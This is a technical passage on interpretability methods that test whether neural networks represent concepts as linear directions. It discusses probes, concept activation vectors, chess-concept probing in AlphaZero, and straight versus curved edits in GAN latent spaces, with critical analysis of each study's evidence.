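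Neither check shows that training produced the direction. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) recounts that Cover dealt with points no plane can separate by mapping them nonlinearly into a space with more dimensions. An untrained network can do the same, which helps explain the 2% error on random layers. To attribute a feature to the trained network, one also has to probe the raw input and, ideally, the same network before training.

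### Concept activation vectors

A probe can detect a feature that the network does not use. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to address this problem. TCAV measures whether a small step along a concept's direction would raise the score of a class.

To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to tell their activations apart at a chosen layer, and its normal vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. Let h(a) be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations a at that layer. The sensitivity of a picture to the concept is the directional derivative

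S = ∇h(a) · v,

the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

For example, a layer might have two units, a stripes vector v = (0.6, 0.8), and a zebra score h(a) = 3a₂ − a₁². The gradient of h is (−2a₁, 3), so the sensitivity to stripes is S = 0.6 × (−2a₁) + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 − 1.2a₁. For four zebra pictures with a₁ equal to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, the sensitivities are 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and −1.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it would still be 0.75 if the zebra score were a thousand times less sensitive to everything.

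As Cover's result implies, a classifier will produce a vector even when the concept is a random set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. Meaningless vectors should average 0.5 because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and their scores add up to 1. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

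The test is fairly easy to pass. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.009, so a mean of 0.52 would count as significant. The test shows that the result does not depend on which random pictures the user drew, but it cannot show that the striped pictures have only stripes in common, because every run uses the same concept pictures.

Most of the results on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, another CNN, were as hoped. For example, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others, such as the relevance of "female" to "apron", suggested biases in the training data. With only 30 pictures per concept, TCAV ranked arms as the most important of the concepts tested for "dumbbell". This agreed with earlier work in which a synthesised image of a dumbbell included an arm.

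Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks where they could estimate how much each concept mattered. They wrote captions such as "cab" into the training pictures and trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong. A network that relied on the caption should do badly on pictures without one, so they used accuracy on those pictures to estimate what each network had learned to use. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, did much worse. Fifty people used these maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network, and they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

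This is good evidence that TCAV can detect a large difference in what a network relies on, but weaker evidence that the vector represents only the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the three most similar were pinstripes. The vector apparently reflected business clothes, which is reasonable given the pictures used to train it but isn't quite what "CEO" means.

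A concept vector also belongs to one layer. GoogLeNet's vectors for colours separated their concepts well at every depth, but its vectors for objects and people did much better in later layers. TCAV scores also change with depth. The link between a racial group and "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output, while stripes affected "zebra" from earlier layers. A claim that the network uses a concept is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, as can happen near the output, the gradient is the same for every picture, so each run can only return a score of 0 or 1.

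The choice of fitting method can also change the conclusion, because TCAV uses a vector made for reading a feature to write that feature. In the earlier example with overlapping directions for smiling (s) and glasses (g), adding the vector that reads smiles also weakened the glasses. If a network's "wears glasses" score were an exact reading of the glasses, TCAV would assign smiling a negative effect on that score in every face, even though a step along s would leave the score unchanged.

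One could instead subtract the average activations of the other faces from those of the smiling faces. If glasses are equally common in both groups, the difference is a multiple of s, which is the right answer. If smiling people in the sample wear glasses more often, the difference will also include some of g, which is misleading in the other direction. No fitting rule is reliable for every dataset, so a TCAV result that holds under only one rule is suspect.

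### How many channels a concept needs

Network Dissection looked for the one channel that best matched each concept. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) used the same labelled images but combined channels. For each concept, it learned a weight for every channel of a layer, then either marked the pixels where the weighted sum exceeded a threshold (segmentation) or predicted whether the image contained the concept (classification). Choosing a single channel is the special case in which all the other weights are zero.

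In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, combinations of channels did as well as or better than the best single channel for most concepts at every layer. The share of such concepts ranged from 85.0% to 90.2% for classification. For segmentation, it fell from 91.6% in the first convolutional layer to 75.7% in the fifth. When a single channel did better, the concept usually had few examples or took up less than 1% of the image. Of the 133 concepts that a single channel classified better in the fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. A classifier with 256 weights easily overfits on so little data, so these results are weak evidence that a single channel describes those concepts better.

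To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and refitted the weights. In the fifth layer, segmentation was best with 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Classification of most kinds of concept stopped improving at about 50 channels, though scenes needed only about 15. These figures are averages over categories. The decline beyond 8 channels for materials and parts probably reflects unstable training, since a larger set of channels can always reproduce what a smaller one does. *Net2Vec*'s 16-channel version became a standard baseline, for example in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023).

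Channels also responded to more than one concept. One in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of channels were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation. In the later layers, a substantial share of channels were not the best match for any concept. In many pictures that contained a dog, the best "dog" channel marked no correct pixels. An overlap score pooled over the whole dataset hides this failure.

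Combinations of channels beat single channels by a factor of five or six in networks trained without human labels, compared with two to four in networks trained on labels. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that training without labels spreads these concepts over more channels. Training a network to output "dog" could plausibly encourage a channel for dogs, in which case the number of dog channels would partly reflect the choice of labels.

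Fong and Vedaldi also tried arithmetic on the weight vectors, as others had done with words. The vector for grass plus blue minus green was nearest to sky, but the cosine between the two was only 0.17, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The best match among 682 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.19. So the only evidence is which concept ranked first, and a handful of examples is too few to judge that.

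### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the convolutional network of DeepMind's chess program. An image classifier might contain human concepts simply because people chose its labels and took its photographs, but AlphaZero learned from games against itself. Its network has 20 blocks, each with 256 channels on the 8 by 8 board, which gives 16,384 activations after each block.

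McGrath and colleagues took their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probes for continuous concepts on a further 30,000. 100,000 points are about six times the number of dimensions, so by Cover's count a plane could separate practically none of their random labellings. They still ran two controls, one on random targets and one on the raw board. They also put an L1 penalty on the weights, so that each probe used only a small fraction of the activations.

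After 64,000 training steps, the probe for Stockfish's overall score explained more than 75% of the variation between positions (r² > 0.75) from the tenth block onwards, whereas early in training it explained very little. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Many concepts were easier to read from the network than from the board, and a second training run gave similar results. So a network can develop linearly readable human concepts without being trained on human labels, at least in a game where any strong player needs some of those concepts because of the rules.

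Some concepts never became readable, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. There are usually more pawns than other pieces on the board, so the L1 penalty may have prevented the probe from using enough activations. The penalty did affect the result for the difference between the two sides' piece counts. This difference is a linear function of the board, so an unrestricted probe could read it perfectly from the input, but the sparse probes, which could use only a few activations, could read it only after the network was trained.

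Other concepts, including threats, became readable in early blocks and then much less readable in later ones. A study of only the last layer would have missed these concepts. The network may discard the information after using it or re-encode it nonlinearly.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors. In 12 of these positions, the probe predicted too high a score for White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function need not account for a half-finished exchange of queens because Stockfish's search will play it out. The probe had evidently found AlphaZero's own assessment, which usually agrees with Stockfish's but is a different quantity.

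Held-out positions generally cannot reveal such a substitute, because a substitute that tracks the concept in the training games will also track it in the test games. Changing the activations would be a stronger test, but McGrath and colleagues warn that it could push the network into states it never normally enters. Chess concepts are also entangled. For example, if a queen is pinned against its king, removing the threat to the queen puts the king in check. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), dropped the labels and looked for concepts missing from human play, then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them.

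### Grammatical number in an LSTM

To predict "are" in "The letters from the lawyer are late", a language model has to retain the information that "letters" is plural while it processes the singular noun "lawyer". Researchers who study recurrent networks call their probes diagnostic classifiers. *Under the Hood* (2018) describes classifiers trained to predict whether the subject was singular or plural from the activations of an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. Classifiers trained on the gates beat the 50% chance level, but those trained on the memory cell and the hidden state did best.

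The probe's accuracy changed in a similar way over the sentence whether or not the LSTM later predicted the correct verb form. So even when a probe can detect a plural in the LSTM, the LSTM may still not predict a plural verb. Testing whether the probe's direction can be used to change the verb requires a separate experiment.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how many units carry the feature. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found that two units carried most of the information about number over long distances. Other units that track the structure of the sentence partly controlled these two. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the activation of one such unit followed the link between the main subject and its verb across many kinds of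 sentence. Number was concentrated in fewer units than sentiment, for which thousands of units held nearly the same information as the well-known sentiment unit. Perhaps number suits a memory cell with its own gates better than sentiment does, because the network has to store number at one word and release it at another.

### Separable concepts without a single direction

All these probes can separate two classes perfectly even when the network has no common direction for the difference between them, and a held-out set from the same collection cannot reveal this. Imagine that a network stores pictures of the numbers 2 and 3 in two dimensions. Handwritten 2s are at (0, 0) and handwritten 3s at (1, 0). Pictures of two dots are also at (0, 0), but pictures of three dots are at (0, 1). A probe trained on both kinds of picture would score 100%, because the line x + y = 0.5 separates the twos from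 the threes. But the step from 2 to 3 is along the x-axis for digits and along the y-axis for dots, so the two kinds of picture share no direction for "one more".

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested how often this happens. They studied 46 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a vector) and ten changes of concept, including 2 to 3, clean to dirty, young to old and dog to horse. They divided the pictures for each concept into groups they call regimes, which for numbers were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered objects such as spheres.

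At least ten of the encoders are convolutional: three ResNet versions of CLIP (RN50, RN101 and RN50x4), ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, EfficientNet-B0 and B4, and ConvNeXt-B and L. CLIP networks learn to match pictures with captions, while the other CNNs listed learned from class labels. Most of the remaining encoders are vision transformers. For the CNNs, the vector was the final layer's activations averaged over the grid.

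The measurement works as follows:

1. Within one regime, pair each picture of a 2 with a picture of a 3 so that the total distance between paired vectors is as small as possible. The aim is for the two pictures in a pair to differ in little except the number.
2. Subtract the vectors in each pair to get a step from 2 to 3.
3. Compare each step with the average of all the other steps by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The mean of these cosines is the direction consistency within the regime.
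4. Compare the average step from one regime with the individual steps in another. This gives the consistency across regimes.
5. Test whether each result is higher than the result for randomly paired pictures.

Directions were more consistent than chance in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within regimes, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests across regimes. The share across regimes varied by concept: 99.3% for dog to horse, 94.6% for young to old, 46.9% for 2 to 3 and 18.3% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and that wrinkles look alike on faces and hands, whereas three fingers and a written 3 have almost nothing visual in common.

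Training seems to matter too. In a vision transformer trained on class labels, 8 of the 12 comparisons between number regimes were no better than chance, while in a CLIP model all 12 were better. But the test is so sensitive that cosines as low as 0.03 counted as better than chance. In the CLIP model, the average step for fingers had a mean cosine of 0.23 with the steps for handwritten digits. The digit steps vary, and their mean cosine with their own average was only 0.66. Dividing 0.23 by 0.66 gives a rough cosine of 0.35 between the two average directions, an angle of about 70 degrees. The same estimate gives about 45 degrees for dots and spheres in SigLIP, a related model family. These models therefore seem to have related directions for "one more" rather than a single shared one.

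The pairing is another reason for caution, because choosing the closest partners can make the steps agree slightly even where there is no concept to find, and the random comparison does not include pairing. Shuffling the labels within a regime and then pairing the pictures would be a stricter control. Most of the within-regime cosines shown for numbers and cleanliness are between 0.3 and 0.8, probably too high for the pairing to explain, but some of the barely significant results might not remain significant under this control.

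Sonthalia and colleagues do not report separate results for CNNs, but their overall figures limit how many within-regime tests the CNNs could have failed. Each encoder had 55 of these tests, and about 23 failed in total. Even if every failure came from the ten CNNs listed above, they would have passed about 96% of their tests. The overall figures do not set a useful limit across regimes, because nearly half of all those tests failed. Seven of the ten CNNs were trained on class labels, as was the vision transformer with the most fragmented numbers, which is a reason to test them but does not show that they share this fragmentation.

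Encoders with more consistent directions within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions across them. The rank correlations for the ten concepts ranged from 0.38 to 0.89, though Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. They also used the average step from one regime as a probe in another, after centring the new regime with five pictures from each class. The probe was more accurate in encoders whose directions agreed better across regimes, with correlations of 0.77 for numbers, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for foggy to sunny. Testing a probe on an unseen kind of picture takes little extra work and can distinguish a shared direction from a plane that happens to separate several unrelated ones.

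## Editing images along straight lines in GAN latent space

Probes don't show whether moving along a direction would change the feature. In a GAN, a researcher can easily test this by adding a vector to a latent code, running the generator again and comparing the two images.

### Averaged codes in DCGAN

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) ran the first well-known experiments of this kind in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They introduced DCGAN, a family of convolutional GANs that trained more stably than earlier ones. Its generator turns a code of 100 random numbers, each between −1 and 1, into a 64 by 64 pixel picture. They trained one generator on about 350,000 faces and tried the arithmetic that Mikolov and colleagues had applied to word vectors. They took the codes of smiling women, subtracted those of women with neutral expressions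 and added those of men with neutral expressions. The generator turned the resulting code into a picture of a smiling man. The same arithmetic on the pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces.

This worked consistently only when Radford and colleagues averaged the codes of three examples for each concept. Single examples gave unstable results. One likely reason is that the code for one smiling woman also determines her hair, her pose and the background, and averaging dilutes these. Another is that adding and subtracting single codes puts more coordinates outside the range from −1 to 1 on which the generator was trained. If the codes are treated as independent random draws, about a third of the coordinates fall outside this range when three single codes are combined, compared with about 8% when each is an average of three codes.

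They also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. They report that adding multiples of it to random codes "reliably" turned the faces. This is better evidence for a direction than the arithmetic is, because the same vector worked on faces that were not used to make it. But they again show only a selection of pictures and give no success rate. Ayyubi (2019) repeated the arithmetic with published DCGAN weights in *GANspection* and found the pictures too poor to judge. The results were clearer with PGGAN, the Progressive GAN used in GAN Dissection, though Ayyubi shows only one example each for smiling and for curly brown hair.

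Radford and colleagues made a different kind of edit by switching off channels inside a generator trained on bedrooms. They drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated images, then fitted a logistic regression to the activations of the second-highest convolutional layer to predict whether an activation came from inside a box. The regression gave 200 channels a positive weight, and they switched off all 200 at every position. In new images, most of the windows disappeared, and some turned into doors or mirrors. The rest of the room stayed similar, but image quality dropped.

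The edit removes a 200-dimensional subspace, so it is weak evidence that "window" has a single direction. It also lacks a control like the one in GAN Dissection, which switched off random channels for comparison.

### From a boundary to an edit

InterFaceGAN replaced the handful of examples with half a million. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, studied pose, smile, age, gender and glasses in generators whose latent codes have 512 dimensions. They drew the codes from a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The method has five steps:

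1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes.
2. Score every face for the attribute with a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs.
3. Keep the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring faces.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine to 70% of these codes. This is a linear classifier that leaves as wide a gap as it can between its plane and the nearest points of each group.
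5. Scale the vector perpendicular to the plane to length 1 and call it n.

They tested the plane on the remaining 6,000 confident examples and then on the 480,000 faces left out at the third step.

| PGGAN, accuracy (%) | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident held-out faces | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| The other 480,000 faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

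The first row comes from the 4% of faces that are easiest to classify, so it is weaker support for a linear boundary than it appears. A fairly noisy linear relation would produce both rows. If the age score and the reading n · z were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.71, their signs would agree for about 75% of all faces and about 99% of the top and bottom 2%. On this rough model, the direction accounts for about half of the variation in the age score. The other half could be errors by the ResNet, which Shen and colleagues distrust on middle-aged faces, or some part of age that depends nonlinearly on the code.

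To edit a face, they replace z with z + αn. They assume the attribute's score is λ(n · z) for some positive constant λ, so the edit should raise the score by λα. This assumption cannot be exactly right for every attribute. It implies that the plane where the score is zero passes through the origin, with half of all random codes on each side, but few PGGAN faces have glasses.

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, tested the edits by running the attribute classifier on 2,000 edited faces and recording how much each score had changed. In the W space of StyleGAN, a later face generator, the score of the intended attribute rose by between 0.41 (glasses) and 0.54 (age). This test is much better than judging a few faces by eye, but it is somewhat circular because an attribute classifier also supplied the labels for the boundary. An edit that raised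 the score only because the classifier made a mistake would count as a success.

Re-scoring also measures side effects. Editing age in PGGAN hardly changed the glasses score, but editing glasses raised the age score a lot. The angle between the two directions is the same either way, so the angle alone cannot explain the difference. The scores may differ in how fast they respond, or glasses may appear only once the latent code passes some threshold.

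### One edit and one projection

In PGGAN, the age and gender directions have a cosine of 0.49. Positive readings mean older and male. Take a face with an age reading of −0.5 and a gender reading of −1, so a fairly young woman. Adding 3 times the age direction changes the readings to

age: −0.5 + 3 × 1 = 2.5

gender: −1 + 3 × 0.49 = 0.47.

The code has crossed the gender boundary, so the picture probably shows an old man. Shen and colleagues observed exactly this problem. They fixed it by subtracting from the age direction its projection onto the gender direction:

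p = n(age) − 0.49 n(gender).

The dot product of p with the gender direction is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, and with the age direction it is 1 − 0.49² = 0.76. Adding 3p therefore raises the age reading to 1.78 and leaves the gender reading at −1. Reaching an age reading of 2.5 requires adding 3.95p. Since p has length 0.87, the code then moves 3.44 instead of 3, so keeping the gender reading fixed makes the edit about 15% longer.

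The two original vectors are for reading, and p is for writing, like the separate writing vectors in the opening example of smiling and glasses. To hold several attributes fixed, one takes the edited attribute's direction and subtracts its projection onto the subspace spanned by the fixed attributes' directions. This protects only those attributes. In one edit that Shen and colleagues show, the hair ran into the background because neither was held fixed.

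The cosine of 0.49 was to be expected. For a standard Gaussian code, the correlation between two readings equals the cosine between their directions. If older people in the training photographs are more often men, and the generator reproduces this, two accurate linear readings cannot be at right angles. The measurements fit well:

| PGGAN | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
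|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and age | −0.06 | −0.01 |

When an age edit also changes gender, the overlap comes from the training photographs and the choice of a Gaussian latent code. It doesn't necessarily mean that the generator failed to separate the two attributes.

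### The Z and W spaces of StyleGAN

StyleGAN has two latent spaces. A small network maps a code z from the Gaussian space Z to a vector w in a second space, W, and the generator feeds w to each of its 18 convolutional layers. The distribution of w is learned and need not be Gaussian, so two attributes can be correlated in W even if their directions are at right angles.

Shen and colleagues found that linear boundaries separated attributes better in W than in Z, and that nearly all the boundaries in W were at right angles to each other. Short edits gave similar pictures in both spaces, but long edits worked better in W. For example, turning a head a long way in Z also changed the skin colour.

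However, orthogonal directions did not guarantee independent edits. Ageing a face in W still tended to add glasses, although the age and glasses directions were almost orthogonal. Subtracting the projection onto the glasses direction helped in Z, where the two directions overlapped, but not in W, where there was almost nothing to subtract. Shen and colleagues suggest that W had encoded ageing and glasses together as one "style". In the later version, they also suggest that linear classifiers may find inaccurate boundaries in W because its distribution is more complicated than Z's. In either case, the cosine between two fitted directions poorly predicts how much the edits will interfere.

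Each layer receives its own copy of w, so an edit can add a direction at only some layers. Adding the gender direction at only the third and fourth layers raised the gender score by 0.44, compared with 0.45 for adding it at all 18. Pose depended mostly on the first two layers. Editing the last ten layers had almost no effect on any of the attributes. A claim about a direction in W should therefore specify which layers receive the edit.

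Shen and colleagues also checked whether an edited face still looked like the same person. They ran the pictures before and after each edit through a face-recognition network and measured the difference, with larger numbers meaning the faces were less alike.

| Change in identity | PGGAN, Z | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
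| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Glasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

W preserved identity best for every attribute except pose. Some of the identity changes are not clearly failures, since glasses and a turned head also make real people harder to recognise. The large identity change for age in PGGAN is stronger evidence against the direction representing age alone.

*Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) points out that researchers have trained style-based generators with a penalty on the curvature of the intermediate space, W, which encourages straight lines to be the shortest paths. If a generator was trained this way, successful straight-line edits in its W space are weaker evidence that generators learn linear features without such a penalty.

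### Codes that the generator has never met

A random code's component along any unit direction has a standard deviation of 1, and fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from a boundary through the origin. When Shen and colleagues moved codes beyond about that distance to edit gender, the pictures stopped looking like the same person. They argue that this does not affect their account of the latent space, since such codes almost never occur. That seems a sound defence of the direction within the usual range, but it also means that the evidence for linearity covers only that range.

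Averaging also takes codes out of the usual range, because it shortens them. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, analysed the length of Gaussian codes. In d dimensions the squared length averages d and varies little relative to that average, so nearly all codes lie in a thin shell of radius √d. With 512 dimensions the radius is about 22.6 and the standard deviation of the length is about 0.7. The midpoint between two random codes is shorter by a factor of √2, or about 16 units long, which is some nine standard deviations below the average. The mean of three codes is only about 13 units long.

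An ordinary edit hardly changes the length of the latent code. If n is roughly perpendicular to z, adding 3n lengthens the code from 22.6 to 22.8. Short edits can therefore work well even in a generator that fails at the midpoint between two faces.

Kilcher and colleagues tested an extreme case, with two endpoints on opposite sides of the origin. Pictures along the straight line between them became unrecognisable near the middle, and the discriminator's output dropped sharply there. On a path around the sphere, the discriminator's output stayed level, but the pictures often had little relation to either endpoint. Spherical paths also lack the simple vector arithmetic of straight lines.

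Their own remedy was to change the distribution of the codes. They still drew each code's direction at random but chose the lengths so that many codes were close to the origin. A generator trained on these codes produced smooth transitions along straight lines, with rather average faces in the middle. An error score for attribute arithmetic fell from 0.0075 to 0.0056. In spaces with few dimensions, straight lines already worked well with the Gaussian generator. So whether straight lines work depends partly on the chosen distribution of codes, not only on what the generator has learned.

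The length problem also depends on the architecture. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, describes its input space Z as normalised. If a generator rescales every code to the same length, the straight line between two codes and the arc between them produce the same pictures at different speeds. The paper recommends arcs in Z and straight lines in W. It treats the appearance of a feature halfway along a straight path, when neither endpoint has that feature, as a sign that the latent space has not separated its features properly.

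### Straight and curved paths

If straight edits fail at long distances, a path that changes direction might do better. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, compared the two, mostly in BigGAN, a generator that makes pictures of a thousand classes of object. They studied zooming, shifting, rotating and recolouring, which a computer can also do directly to a picture. This let them learn a vector w without labels, by minimising the average of

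L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α)).

Here G(z) is the generated picture, edit(G(z), α) is the same picture after an edit of strength α, such as a zoom, and L measures how much the two pictures differ. The same vector had to work for every latent code and every class.

For the curved path, they trained a small network f that moves a code a fixed small distance, in a direction that can depend on where the code is. They applied it repeatedly to make larger changes. The step has to be fixed for a simple reason. Suppose the update were z + αF(z) for any α. Zooming twice by a given amount has the same effect as one zoom twice as strong, so two steps must end at the same place as one double step:

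z + 2αF(z) = z + αF(z) + αF(z₁), where z₁ = z + αF(z).

This gives F(z) = F(z₁). The direction cannot change along the way, and the path is straight again.

Jahanian and colleagues concluded that the straight path was as effective as the curved one. In their zooming example, the straight path fell short of the intended zoom but kept the picture more realistic. Their numerical comparison relates how much an attribute varied in the training photographs of each class to how far the path could shift it in generated pictures. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.59 for straight paths and 0.49 to 0.60 for curved ones. These correlations show that variety in the photographs limits both kinds of edit, but do not measure which kind gives better pictures.

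Adding one vector did not change the feature in every picture, although the failures followed a pattern. A vector that recoloured sports cars did not recolour fire engines, which are nearly always red in photographs. A redness vector changed jellyfish but not goldfinches. Image quality also got worse with vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels, and with zooms in or out beyond a factor of eight.

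In *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020) found straight directions for shifting and zooming without generating any images. BigGAN's first layer computes Az + b from the latent code z, where A and b are its learned weights and offsets, and arranges the result on a 4 by 4 grid. For a shift, they looked for the vector q that brings A(z + q) + b closest on average to P(Az + b), where P shifts the grid by one position. Since z averages zero, the Az term does not affect the best choice of q. Finding q is then an ordinary least-squares problem, making Aq as close as possible to Pb − b, and it has an exact solution.

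These directions had effects similar to Jahanian's and took about a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. This suggests that the architecture explains much of why shifts work. The later layers apply the same filters at every position, so shifting the first grid should roughly shift the whole picture. This explanation would not cover edits to smiling or age.

They then compared straight paths with several curved ones. One follows a great circle, which keeps the length of the code constant. Another, which they call a Neumann walk, shrinks the old code a little before each step, so the path settles at an endpoint. After five steps, the curved paths for shifting and zooming produced images with lower Fréchet distances from real images than the straight paths did, but their effects were slightly weaker. Over long distances, the straight paths ended in distorted pictures.

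One test compared four kinds of path for zooming in on generated Labradors. BigGAN places small dogs anywhere in the picture but large dogs mostly in the centre, so zooming in tends to move the dog as well. The average sideways shift was 0.01 on a "small circle" path, which leaves nearly all the other main directions unchanged, and 0.06 to 0.10 on the other three. The small circle also enlarged the dog least, to an average area of 0.76 compared with 0.80 to 0.85.

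The two studies seem to disagree about which path shape produces more realistic images, but in both, the path with more realistic images also changed the feature less. A fair comparison of image quality would use paths that change the feature by the same amount.

Other researchers have let the direction vary from the start. WarpedGANSpace, which the survey *3D GANs and Latent Space* (2023) describes, learns a set of curved paths without labels. *ContraCLIP* (2022), which builds on it, gives the formula. Each path follows the gradient of a function

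f(z) = Σ [exp(−γᵢ‖z − qᵢ‖²) − exp(−γᵢ‖z + qᵢ‖²)],

where the points qᵢ and the widths γᵢ are learned. Each pair of terms forms a hill at qᵢ and a valley at −qᵢ, and the path runs uphill. If γᵢ is very small, the hill is so broad that its gradient is close to 4γᵢqᵢ everywhere, and the path is nearly straight. Straight paths are thus a limiting case, and training could have settled on them.

The training measures how easily a second network can tell which path produced a change in the picture. Success shows that the paths have distinct effects, but not that each effect is one nameable feature or that the feature requires a curved path. ContraCLIP instead trains the paths so that the changes in the picture match pairs of contrasting sentences, which connects the paths to meanings more directly.

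*StyleFlow* (Abdal, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) edits labelled attributes with a continuous normalising flow, an invertible map that depends on the attributes and moves each point according to a learned differential equation. The method edits a face by running its latent code backwards through the map with the old attributes and forwards with the new ones, so every face gets its own path. The paper demonstrates detailed edits of faces and cars, in both photographs and generated images. These edits show that curved paths are useful, but showing that the features themselves are curved would require evidence that straight edits of equal strength do worse on the same faces.

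*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) gives more direct evidence of curvature. It computes a separate set of main directions at each point of W in StyleGAN2. These sets differed more between points that were further apart, so a direction that suits one face may suit another less well. In comparisons by eye over a distance of 12 units, straight paths along these local directions were more stable than straight paths along directions shared by the whole space. Curved paths that recomputed the direction along the way rarely broke down. A single direction therefore seems to be a good approximation for short edits, but a worse one as edits get longer.

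Jahanian and colleagues also tried to make the straight paths longer by training a generator and its vector together on shifted or zoomed pictures. On handwritten digits, this worked better than learning the vector afterwards. On CIFAR-10, none of their versions produced realistic edits, and joint training did worst.

### A latent code is an input

Adding a vector to a latent code changes the generator's input, so a successful edit shows how the generator responds to that change. It does not show that the network formed a representation of smiling from an image of a smiling face, as a hidden layer of an image classifier might, because the generator receives a random code as input and never an image.

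Even a perfect linear readout of smiling from z would therefore describe how the generator maps codes to pictures. Such a result would be substantial, because a network could have scattered smiling and unsmiling faces across thousands of small regions. But some of the linearity may be expected. Almost any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance, so a small edit that works along one line is weak evidence by itself. The fact that the same vector works for many unrelated codes is more informative. For comparison, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that random directions also changed BigGAN's pictures, but each one changed several properties together, such as the object's size, position and pose.

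The W space is an intermediate case. The network computes w, so training produced the arrangement of W. But the network computes w from random numbers, and the directions in W still describe how to specify a picture rather than how to recognise one.

A GAN's discriminator, unlike its generator, takes pictures as input. Radford and colleagues trained a DCGAN on ImageNet pictures, then fitted a linear classifier to the discriminator's activations on CIFAR-10, which the GAN was not trained on. This provides evidence about features formed from images. The classifier reached 82.8% accuracy, though a much simpler method based on k-means clustering reached 80.6%.

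Editing a photograph with a generator requires a latent code for that photograph. Shen and colleagues tried two ways of finding one. Searching for the code took about three minutes per photograph, while a trained encoder took less than 0.1 seconds but preserved the person's identity less well. Inverting PGGAN worked badly. In the earlier version of the study, its reconstructions tended to look Western even when the photograph showed an East Asian face. When the reconstruction is a different face, we learn little about the photograph by editing the reconstruction's smile. With a good encoder, the code does depend on the face given to the combined system, but the perception of that face happens in the encoder rather than the generator.

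## Adding and removing directions inside convolutional and recurrent networks

In a convolutional or recurrent network, a researcher can change the activations at a chosen layer or time step and let the rest of the network run. Unlike a probe, this tests whether the later layers respond to a direction. It also changes something the network has computed, which a GAN edit does not.

Replacing the activations a with a − (d · a)d removes a unit direction d completely by setting the component along d to 0. But 0 may be far outside the component's usual range. If ordinary inputs give values between 8 and 12, setting the component to 10 for every input removes the same information while changing the activations less.

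### Controls for an edit

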